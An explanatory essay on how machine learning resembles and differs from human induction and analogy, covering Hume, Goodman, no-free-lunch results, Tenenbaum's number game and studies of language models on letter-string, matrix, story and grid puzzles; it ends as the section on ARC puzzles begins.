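# How machine learning resembles human induction and analogy, and what the differences mean for ethical judgement

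## Induction, analogy and self-checking: the ideas needed

Induction means inferring a general rule, or a verdict on a new case, from examples that do not guarantee it. Analogy means applying a conclusion from a known case to a new one because the same relations hold in both. Neither proves its conclusion, but people rely on both all the time, in ethics as much as anywhere. A girl whose parents scold her for reading her sister's diary, and later for listening at a door, may conclude by induction that prying is wrong. Years later, she may use analogy when she leaves a colleague's open email account alone because the situation reminds her of the diary.

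In machine learning, programmers let an algorithm find patterns in examples and extend them to new cases, instead of writing the rule themselves. Its best-known products are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to follow instructions. People also reason from examples to new cases, so psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked how far the resemblance to human thinking goes. The question has some practical importance when people ask these systems what is right or wrong. A person who reaches a moral conclusion can, at least sometimes, go back and check it, but it is much less clear whether a learned system does anything comparable.

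Both fields use the word "generalisation" for what a person or system does with cases it has not met before. The examples it has already met do not determine how it should treat new ones, a problem philosophers recognised long before computers existed.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

In 1739, David Hume asked what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed. In his example, bread that looks a certain way has always nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers call the uniformity of nature. Pure reasoning cannot establish this assumption, because it establishes only what cannot be denied without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in nature changing tomorrow. Experience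 cannot establish it either, since arguing that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far assumes the point in question.

Hume attributed inductive inferences to custom, a kind of instinct that leads people to expect heat when they see a flame, without any argument in between. Commentators still disagree about how sceptical he meant to be. Henderson notes that some read him as saying only that no reasoning lies behind induction, while others read him as saying that induction is unjustified. The weaker reading is enough for a comparison with machines, because it implies that induction depends on something besides logic and the examples.

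Even if nature is uniform, we still have to say in which respects. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how difficult this is with an invented colour word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is examined before a certain future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Suppose a gemmologist has examined many emeralds before *t* and all were green. They were also all grue, so her observations support "all emeralds are grue" as well as they support "all emeralds are green". But the two rules give different predictions for an emerald first examined after *t*, which would have to be blue to be grue. One can invent any number of such words, each with its own prediction.

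Goodman argued that mentioning a date does not disqualify "grue". Imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) as their basic colour words. They would define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the word that mentions a date. Which definitions need a date depends on the language one starts from, so we cannot tell good rules from bad by the form of their words.

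Goodman answered that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have based far more past predictions on it. Like Hume's appeal to custom, this describes what people do without proving them right. It also suggests that a system trained on human writing should favor "green" for a similar reason, since it learns from the record of past use.

### No free lunch

Computer scientists proved a related, quantitative result in the 1990s. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published first, show that all learning algorithms do equally well, and no better than guessing, when their performance is averaged over every possible way the unseen cases could turn out.

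Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a breakfast example. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction method, such as "always guess tasty" or "guess the opposite of yesterday", is right every day in exactly one history, wrong on one day in three histories, wrong on two days in three, and wrong every day in one. Every method therefore has an average error of one half across the eight histories.

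A similar count works for numerical rules. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Nearly everyone will say that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. One such rule calculates x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) and keeps only the remainder after division by 19, which turns 0 into 9.

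Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent. Treating every history as equally likely amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, so it is no surprise that learning fails. They propose a more modest claim that needs no averaging: for any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. Any such method must therefore have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the examples equally well.

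The theorems cover only methods that fix in advance which conclusion follows from which data, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that everyday human reasoning may not work that way. Goodman's argument is better suited to people. People who have seen only green emeralds expect more green ones, although the emeralds they have seen fit "grue" equally well. So people have an inductive bias too, whether or not anybody could write it down as an algorithm.

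Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot explain the bias, because learning from experience already requires one. In their toy model of evolution, each creature in a huge population computes a fixed rule from birth, and tests on 4, 8 and 11 over three successive days kill every creature that answers wrongly. If the population began with all possible rules in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. To do better, the population must start with some rules more common than others. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for rules that take little code to write down, given the information already available. They concede that simplicity is hard to define in any absolute sense, because a rule's length depends on the language it is written in, which is Goodman's point about "grue".

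Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that anyone needs a bias with a universal justification. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that somebody has chosen, and one can fairly ask only that the method do as well as possible with those candidates. This approach seems more usable for judging a particular system because it leads to questions we can answer, such as which assumptions went in and whether they suit the task.

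### An inductive bias with numbers: the number game

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes an experiment that shows people's inductive bias in how they generalise from numbers. Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. They saw one or more accepted numbers, picked at random, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

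After seeing only 16, people gave vague ratings. They thought 8 a little more likely than 9 or 6, and 17 more likely than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every test number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they rated numbers by how close they were to the examples, and the ratings dropped below one half about two or three places beyond the range they had seen.

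The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit "powers of two", but they also fit "even numbers" and "numbers below 80". Tenenbaum explains people's confidence in "powers of two" with Bayes' rule, which makes the credibility of a hypothesis after the examples proportional to its credibility beforehand (the prior) times the probability it gives to the examples (the likelihood). If the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts, a rule that accepts *m* numbers gives each of them a probability of 1/*m*, and any sequence of *n* of them a probability of 1/*m*ⁿ. Among rules that fit the examples, smaller ones therefore gain credibility relative to larger ones, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

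There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). After the single example 16, the likelihood favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After four examples the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, because a program that accepted every even number would produce four powers of two only by coincidence. Counting 1 as a power of two lowers this ratio to about 2,600 to 1, but the conclusion is the same.

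| Candidate rule | Members up to 100 | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2, 64 | Compared with "even numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers under 80 | 79 | 1 in 38,950,081 | about 0.16 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 1 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | about 4,800 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1 in 256 | about 24,400 |

Likelihood alone favours the wrong rule in the bottom row, "powers of two except 4 and 32". This rule fits the examples perfectly and covers fewer numbers than plain "powers of two", so the size principle favours it by about 5 to 1, but no one in the experiment took it seriously. Priors have to exclude it, and Tenenbaum's model does this by leaving it out of its 5,083 candidate rules. The candidates are every unbroken run of numbers between 1 and 100, and a few dozen mathematical properties such as "odd", "square" or "ends in the same digit". The model divides half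 of the prior credibility equally among the runs and the other half equally among the mathematical properties. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" therefore have equal priors, so the final odds between them remain 4,800 to 1.

The model rates a new number by averaging over all the candidate rules, weighted by credibility. When many rules remain credible, the ratings fall off gradually and look like judgements of similarity, but when one dominates, they look like the application of a rule. The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74 per cent for a version that ignored the size of the rules and 47 per cent for one that picked the smallest fitting rule.

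The sample of eight people is small, and the model's success is partly due to Tenenbaum's choice of candidates, which he based on earlier findings about which digits people regard as similar. The experiment makes it plausible that people behave as if they had a bias of this form, but it does not show where they got it. Poth (2022) discusses a later version of the theory in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* and argues that Bayesian accounts should complement explanations based on similarity rather than replace them.

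### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It contains no list of candidate rules with priors attached. In a language model, the formula takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

Training starts from weights that are more or less random. The training program feeds in a piece of real text, say "bread nourishes the people who", and looks up the probability that the network gave to the word that actually follows, "eat". It turns that probability into a penalty, the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability: a network that gave "eat" a probability of 0.1 gets a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.9 gets about 0.1. The program then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate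 of change is the gradient. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a model that predicts text well, including text that was not in its training data. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller sets of examples, so that it follows instructions.

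The loss is only a stand-in for what people want. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) explains that developers of language models use next-word prediction as a proxy because nobody has a formula that fully captures human intentions. The gap is easy to see for ethical questions, because a low loss means that the model predicts what people write, and people write all sorts of things about right and wrong.

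Some of a model's inductive bias comes from its architecture, the way the formula is wired together. Ebtekar and colleagues recount how engineers' hand-designed features for recognising images gave way to networks with only a few built-in assumptions, which have largely given way to designs with weaker assumptions still. Some of the bias also comes from the training procedure. Engineers add terms to the loss that favour solutions likely to hold up on new data, and even without these terms, very large networks often generalise when one might expect them to memorise. Ilievski and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect within the training itself and admit that researchers only partly understand the abilities that result.

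The training text also matters, because what a language model has learned from it acts rather like a prior on a new task, much as years of school arithmetic did for Tenenbaum's eight participants. None of this guarantees that the preferred rule is the intended one. A network can learn a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the given examples but is not the rule they were meant to show.

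### How people generalise, and two comparisons with machines

In a review for *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) describe three mechanisms of human generalisation: simple rules, similarity and abstract rules. Someone learning to tell two families apart might use a simple rule, such as "a small nose means Family A", or judge a new face by its overall similarity to all the faces she remembers. People tend to start with a rule and rely more on similarity as they see the same examples again.

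Abstract rules generalise further, because they apply to kinds of things the learner has not seen. Seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in the order A-B-A recognised that order in new syllables. In another experiment, adults learnt to sort sets of three bars by whether their lengths rose steadily, and then applied the same distinction to the brightness of circles. Length and brightness have no surface similarity, so this transfer is close to analogy.

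Thalmann and Schulz give as much space to failures, which are more informative about human bias. In one study, people and rats learnt equally well to sort items into categories that no simple rule captures, because two features had to be weighed together. On new items, the rats did as well as before but the people did substantially worse, apparently because they relied too heavily on rules. People also tend to replace a curve with a straight line when they learn how one quantity depends on another. The preference for simple rules that helped players of the number game caused errors in these tasks.

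The two reviews partly disagree about machines. Thalmann and Schulz conclude that AI systems use the same mechanisms as people but differ in how they abstract and apply patterns, sometimes with better results and sometimes worse. Ilievski and colleagues argue that both the processes and their products differ. They say that people form sparse concepts, which they can recombine and apply in new domains, helped by strong common-sense assumptions about causes. Statistical systems, in their view, form probability distributions, which can be extended to some extent but fail on tasks too far from the training data.

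Some of this disagreement is probably about what to count as a mechanism. A network can sort objects as a person following a rule would, but its behaviour alone cannot show whether its internal process is similar. Some of the evidence is also ageing. Ilievski and colleagues first posted their article in November 2024, and the models that Thalmann and Schulz report as significantly worse than people at logical reasoning, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology are well behind those of October 2026. It is better to retest the differences on these lists than to treat them as settled limits.

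Induction and analogy are hard to test in machines because a good score may come from memory. Ilievski and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones. Thalmann and Schulz want tasks that are new to whoever takes them, human or machine. Researchers have since altered familiar puzzles for this purpose.

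### Analogy as structure mapping

Mathematical guarantees about generalisation mostly concern new cases that come from the same source as the old ones. Ilievski and colleagues note that the theory is less developed for analogy. Psychology has more to say about analogy, especially Dedre Gentner's 1983 account, called structure mapping. It holds that an analogy matches the relations in one case with those in another and gives little weight to surface features.

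Gentner's standard example compares an atom with the solar system. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. The sun's colour and enormous size have no counterpart in the atom, but this doesn't weaken the analogy. The analogy carries over a set of relations: the sun attracts the planets, it is more massive than they are, and they revolve around it. These relations are connected, because the attraction and the difference in mass explain the revolving. She held that people prefer to carry over connected systems of relations rather than isolated facts. The sun is also hotter than the planets, but people leave this relation out because it plays no part in explaining the orbits.

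The mapping then yields a new conclusion. Someone who knows how the solar system works and learns that an atom's nucleus is heavy and attracts the electrons may infer that the electrons circle it. Physicists once pictured the atom roughly this way, but later gave up the picture because electrons do not travel along orbits as planets do. A well-matched analogy can still lead to a false conclusion, just as a well-supported induction can.

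The preference for relations appears even in very simple cases. Gentner observes that people typically judge the pair AA to be more like BB than like AC, so the relation of sameness outweighs a shared letter. She also reports a proposal to derive this preference from the size principle, on the ground that people favour specific hypotheses over general ones. If that is right, analogy and induction may share more mechanisms than their separate names suggest.

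The diary and the email account match in this way. In both cases someone looks without permission at what another person wanted to keep private, even though paper differs from a screen and a sister from a colleague. Disputes about a moral analogy are often about which relations count. For example, it may matter that the colleague left the account open on purpose, or that the firm owns it and has told everybody so.

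### Metacognition

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control what one does next. The definition goes back to the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who in 1990 distinguished two levels of thought. A person does the task at the object level and keeps track of how it is going at the meta level. Monitoring passes information up to the meta level, and control passes instructions down to the object level. For example, a student learning vocabulary may sense that she hasn't learned a word, which is monitoring, and go over it again, which is control. If she closes the book instead, she has monitored without controlling.

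The number game shows what monitoring can and cannot detect. After seeing only 16, the learner spreads its belief over many rules. A learner that registered this spread could hold back or ask for another example. After four examples, the learner puts nearly all its belief on "powers of two". Suppose the program rejects 32. A learner with Tenenbaum's list of candidate rules will be confident about 32 and wrong, and the spread of its beliefs will not reveal the error, because the true rule was never on the list. Over many games, its calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right, might reveal the problem. Within a single game, the learner would have to question the list itself.

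People are not especially good at that either. Thalmann and Schulz report that when the feature that matters in a task changes, people have a hard time letting go of the old one. But they can sometimes do it, and philosophers call the methodical way of doing it in ethics reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they cohere. The girl with the diary, now a parent who fears that her own child is in danger, may look at the child's messages and decide that her rule against prying was too broad. Or she may keep the rule and decide that her fear is a poor guide.

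## Letter puzzles: can language models reason by analogy?

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. They notice that the last letter of the example has moved one step along the alphabet, so they move the last letter of the new string one step too. The two strings share no letters, so only the relation carries over, as structure mapping predicts.

The example does not logically require the answer i j k m. The rule "replace the last letter with e" fits the example equally well and gives i j k e. The solver has to pick one rule among several that fit, so the puzzle involves a small induction as well as an analogy. Researchers count i j k m as correct because people generally agree on it, and they usually mark i j k e wrong, although it has some justification.

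The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. They require little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet and consist of text, so they are convenient for testing language models. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about what the models' answers show.

### GPT-3 against students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave letter puzzles to 57 students and to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with no special training for the task. The puzzles used six kinds of change: adding the next letter, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, deleting a repeated letter, repairing a broken sequence and sorting a jumbled one. Many had complications that made the new string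 look less like the example. For instance, when the change is to move the last letter forward and the new string has doubled letters, i i j j k k l l should become i i j j k k m m. In another variant, a b c becomes a b d and the solver has to change "cold cool warm" in the same way. The expected answer is "cold cool hot".

GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, mostly because it did better on puzzles without complications. Both did worse on puzzles with complications, and the types of puzzle that the students found hard also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (a correlation of 0.7).

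The second test used digit matrices, three-by-three grids with the last cell blank. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. Webb and colleagues modelled them on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses shapes. Because they invented the digit version for this study, they could be confident that it wasn't in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students, though the best student solved every problem. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.88 times the students' when it had to write the answer and 6.27 times when it could choose from a list.

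But the 54 students did clearly better than GPT-3 at comparing stories. They and GPT-3 read one story and chose which of two others was more analogous to it. Both of the others had similar events, but only one had the same causes and effects. Fifteen of the students chose correctly every time. When the stories had different characters and settings, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing, although early tests of its successor, GPT-4, looked stronger. This test seems the closest of the three to a moral analogy, which also depends on who caused what and why.

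Webb and colleagues also tried a classic problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do it would harm the healthy tissue it passes through. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays so that they meet at the tumour. GPT-3 found it only after reading a story about a general who splits his army and sends it along several roads to a fortress. When two irrelevant stories were added, it missed the connection until it was prompted to consider the earlier stories, and people behave in much the same way. But a person might remember the trick for years, whereas GPT-3 retained nothing once the general's story was no longer in its input.

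### A shuffled alphabet

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had a very general capacity to find relational patterns and extend them to new cases. One objection is that its training data may have included similar puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, pointed out that web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, as Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review. They also asked ChatGPT for examples of such puzzles and it produced some, but they treat this as only circumstantial evidence because ChatGPT had more training data than GPT-3. They were not persuaded by the similar pattern of difficulty for GPT-3 and people either, because puzzles that people find hard may have fewer solutions in the training text.

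They therefore turned the puzzle into a counterfactual task, meaning a familiar puzzle altered so that it is unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. They put a shuffled alphabet in front of each problem. Its first 14 letters were:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

The other twelve, with s almost at the end, followed in an equally jumbled order.

In a reordered alphabet where w comes right after k and q right after r, suppose x y l k becomes x y l w. The last letter has moved one step forward, so t n j r becomes t n j q. Someone who uses the ordinary alphabet by mistake will answer t n j s. Hodel and West also tested a larger step, moving the last letter two places, so that x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a.

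The 121 students did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10 per cent on four of the six types when the puzzle had both a shuffled alphabet and larger steps. Its accuracy held up best on deleting a repeated letter, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet. Hodel and West also tried smaller alterations to check that GPT-3 could handle the new format, and it kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy on all but one type of problem. That seems a rather low threshold, and it leaves open whether GPT-3 had learned the new alphabet.

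Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger and more systematic version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They recruited 263 people online to solve 14 puzzles each, and gave the same kinds of puzzle to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, some an alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and some an invented alphabet of symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets.

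| Complications in the puzzle | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On puzzles without complications, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse when letters moved and worst of all with symbols. As the puzzles got harder this contrast faded, because people did badly too. A single complication cut their accuracy by more than half, and a complication combined with a symbol alphabet cut it further. With three complications, people and models alike scored poorly even on the ordinary alphabet. (GPT-3's figure for one complication flatters it slightly, because the model was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell ran the symbol puzzles of that kind.)

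So people's advantage is mainly on the easy puzzles, where a new alphabet hardly affects them. They find doubled letters or reversed order hard in any alphabet. Their scores also depend on what Webb and colleagues counted as correct. Lewis and Mitchell sorted 184 of the human errors by hand, and 39 per cent followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as "replace the last letter with e".

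### Moving the blank, reordering the stories

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the other two tests. For the digit matrices, they recruited 301 people and either moved the blank from the last cell to a random one or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Digit matrices, per cent correct | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
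| Blank in a random cell | 77.1 | 48.0 | 47.7 |

The models beat people on the original matrices and on the symbol version, so unfamiliar material is not always a problem for them. Lewis and Mitchell left out the symbol matrices that depend on counting up or down, because the symbols have no order. Moving the blank from the last cell lowered both models' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points but did not lower people's. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions, so it had not misread the grid. One possible explanation, which Lewis and Mitchell did not test, is that language models are trained to continue text, and completing a matrix is like continuing a text only when the blank comes last.

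They also looked again at the stories. In one, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects that they are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them. In the first candidate match, a girl called Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the second, she wants the records, finds that she can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. In both candidates Cindy thinks poorly of the records and can't afford them, but in the second her low opinion follows her disappointment and looks like a consolation, so the first is the better match.

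GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 13 of 18 when it came second. People were right 78 per cent of the time in either order. GPT-4's overall score was higher than theirs, at 86 per cent, so the averages alone don't reveal the effect of order. This effect is troubling for anyone who wants a model's opinion on a moral comparison, because the order in which someone mentions two precedents has nothing to do with which is the closer match.

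Lewis and Mitchell also suspected a shortcut, because the correct story often matched the original sentence by sentence and a reader could pick it without following the causes. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's fell from 78 to 70. Eighteen stories are too few to tell whether the change affects GPT-4 more than people, but people apparently used the surface resemblance as well.

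### Was it only the counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) answered the criticism of the letter puzzles in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to work out each letter's position, and that language models are bad at counting items in a list. They concluded that the critics had mistaken a weakness in counting for a weakness in analogy.

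To test this, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Given a shuffled alphabet, it wrote code to replace the letters with their positions. In the alphabet above, x y l k becomes 1 2 3 4 and x y l w becomes 1 2 3 5. The new string t n j r becomes 9 10 11 12, so the answer is 9 10 11 13, or t n j q. This version did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code got 21.7 per cent right. When they told the code-running version not to use code, it got 22.5 per cent, so the improvement came from the code rather than some other feature of that version. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before answering helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

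They also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. The letters were never more than two places apart, but GPT-4 was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, worse than picking one of the possible distances at random.

This reply does refute the view that the models could only repeat solutions to puzzles they had seen. GPT-4 converted the letters into numbers without being told to, and then solved puzzles that were very unlikely to be in its training data. Webb and colleagues add that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones, although people can count letters without a computer.

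Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, because they deny that the puzzles require knowing the letters' positions. A solver can see that q comes after r in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that r is the twelfth letter. They also object that the code turned an unfamiliar puzzle into an ordinary sequence of numbers, when the new alphabet was meant to test whether the idea of "the next one" would carry over to unfamiliar material. Hofstadter and Mitchell had meant to keep arithmetic out of these puzzles from the start. According to Lewis and Mitchell, the code also helped less with repairing or sorting a sequence, where numbers are less useful.

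Before the puzzles, the researchers gave the models an altered alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 was right every time about the next letter and at least 97 per cent of the time about the previous one. It could follow the new order, yet it still solved fewer than half of the simplest puzzles.

These results appear to conflict because the two tests measure different abilities. To solve the puzzle, one must first see that k has moved one step to become w, and then move r one step. The question about the next letter tests only the second step, and GPT-4 had little trouble with it. The question about distances tests something like the first step, and GPT-4 failed it badly. The comparison is imperfect, since Lewis and Mitchell moved at most 20 letters and Webb and colleagues shuffled the whole alphabet, but it suggests that GPT-4 had trouble recognising the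 relation in the example.

Whether this counts as a failure of analogy depends on which steps are part of analogy. Webb and colleagues treat counting as a separate, earlier step that supplies the material for analogical reasoning. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey that compares psychological theories with research on language models, attributes the same failures to difficulty retrieving, abstracting and recasting what the model knows, and treats all three as parts of analogy. On Gentner's account, it is hard to see how a solver could match relations it had not noticed. For someone who relies on the answer, though, being able to predict when the model will fail matters more than knowing which step went wrong.

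Counting also cannot explain the results for the moved blank or the order of the stories, which required no counting of letters, and Webb and colleagues' reply does not address either. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) describes it as an open question whether performance drops on altered puzzles because models fail at analogy or because of some incidental demand of the task. Given the reply, an incidental demand seems a fairly good explanation for the shuffled alphabets but a much weaker one for the stories.

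Webb and colleagues report that 38 per cent of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39 per cent that Lewis and Mitchell had found among people in an earlier study. Such similar errors may suggest that GPT-4 and people reason in similar ways. But the match is fragile, because when Lewis and Mitchell classified the errors of GPT-4 without code, only 22 per cent followed an alternative rule, and for GPT-3 the figure was 6 per cent. The models also made mistakes that people very rarely made, such as reversing the string or going back to the ordinary alphabet.

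Lewis and Mitchell suggest that people cope with the altered puzzles through metacognition, the ability to deliberate about their own thinking. A person who has written t n j s might look up at the alphabet, see that s is nowhere near r, and correct the answer. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because their experiments recorded only answers.

### Children and secret codes

If people's success depended on sophisticated self-monitoring, young children might struggle with a new alphabet. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave short puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Mitchell also worked on this study. Each participant got five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in Greek letters and five in a made-up list of symbols. The researchers described the Greek letters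 and symbols to the children as "secret code" letters.

Part of the symbol list ran `@ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. In one puzzle, `@ %` became `@ ^`, and the question was what `# ~` should become. The second symbol is replaced by the one two places later in the list, so the answer is `# {`. The models saw the list again before every puzzle, received one worked example that people did not get, and could refer back to their earlier answers.

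| Per cent correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did no better than most of the models in the Latin alphabet. They did just as well when the alphabet changed, whereas all four models did considerably worse. An overall score on familiar material therefore seems to be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar material. The children's result also makes metacognition a less obvious explanation for why people perform consistently across alphabets. Perhaps seven-year-olds check their answers, but they may only need to understand what an alphabet is and accept any ordered list as one.

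Stevenson and colleagues also tested the counting explanation, by asking the models which symbol came one or two places before or after another. All the models did worse with two places than with one, which helps to explain their errors on puzzles like the one above. But Claude 3.5 answered these questions about equally well in all three alphabets, and its accuracy on the analogies still fell from 68 to 46 per cent. The models had trouble with rules that depended on the order of the list, but not with rules that only repeated a symbol, much as GPT-3 could still delete a repeated letter from a shuffled alphabet.

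People and models again made different errors. Adults and children never used a literal rule such as "replace the last letter with c", while the models did so in 5 to 21 per cent of their answers. Lewis and Mitchell, however, had found people more inclined to such rules than the models. How human a model's mistakes look seems to depend heavily on the puzzles used.

### A replication, and the models of 2025 and 2026

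GPT-3 is no longer available, so nobody can rerun the original experiment exactly. In a replication also called *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) gave the original materials to Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and added story problems to make that test more sensitive. Their results matched the originals in direction and statistical significance on the digit matrices and the stories, but Mixtral did not surpass people on the letter puzzles. GPT-3's advantage over the students on those puzzles may therefore have been particular to that model.

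All these models are old by the standards of October 2026. The GPT-4 that Lewis and Mitchell tested dates from June 2023, and they chose to leave out reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. There is no known test of a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 on shuffled alphabets. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still cites the results for GPT-3 to GPT-4 when it discusses letter strings. A reasoning model could number the letters in its own text, so it would be surprising if the best ones still had trouble counting. But GPT-4 also improved when it wrote out its steps, and it still did worse than people.

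*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests small open models on three-letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, the models can mostly move the last letter forward in the alphabet, but moving the first letter back is harder. One Gemma model got the first letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

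On a separate set of analogy questions, the models in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) scored between 83 and 91 per cent, but GPT-3 also did well until researchers altered the puzzles. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues gave two reasoning models problems based on Raven's matrices, then a harder set with longer rows, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what each cell contained. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6 to 17.0 per cent, close to chance, although it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning. DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6 to 23.2 per cent. These drops are weaker evidence of brittleness than their size suggests, because the changes made the problems harder, whereas shuffling the alphabet leaves an easy letter puzzle about as easy for people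 as before.

Both of those models date from early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. But the gap may not have closed everywhere. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) found that people still did better than a range of language models on grid puzzles that encode everyday things, such as ice that melts only where hot water touches it.

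## Grid puzzles: a right answer does not show which rule was learnt

In the letter puzzles, researchers mostly had to guess the solver's rule from the answer. Grid puzzles allow many more rules, and researchers have recently begun asking solvers to state the rule as well as give the answer.

The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. In an easy puzzle, the rule is to draw a blue outline around the grey tiles. In a harder one, every group of fewer than three connected tiles of the same colour turns green.

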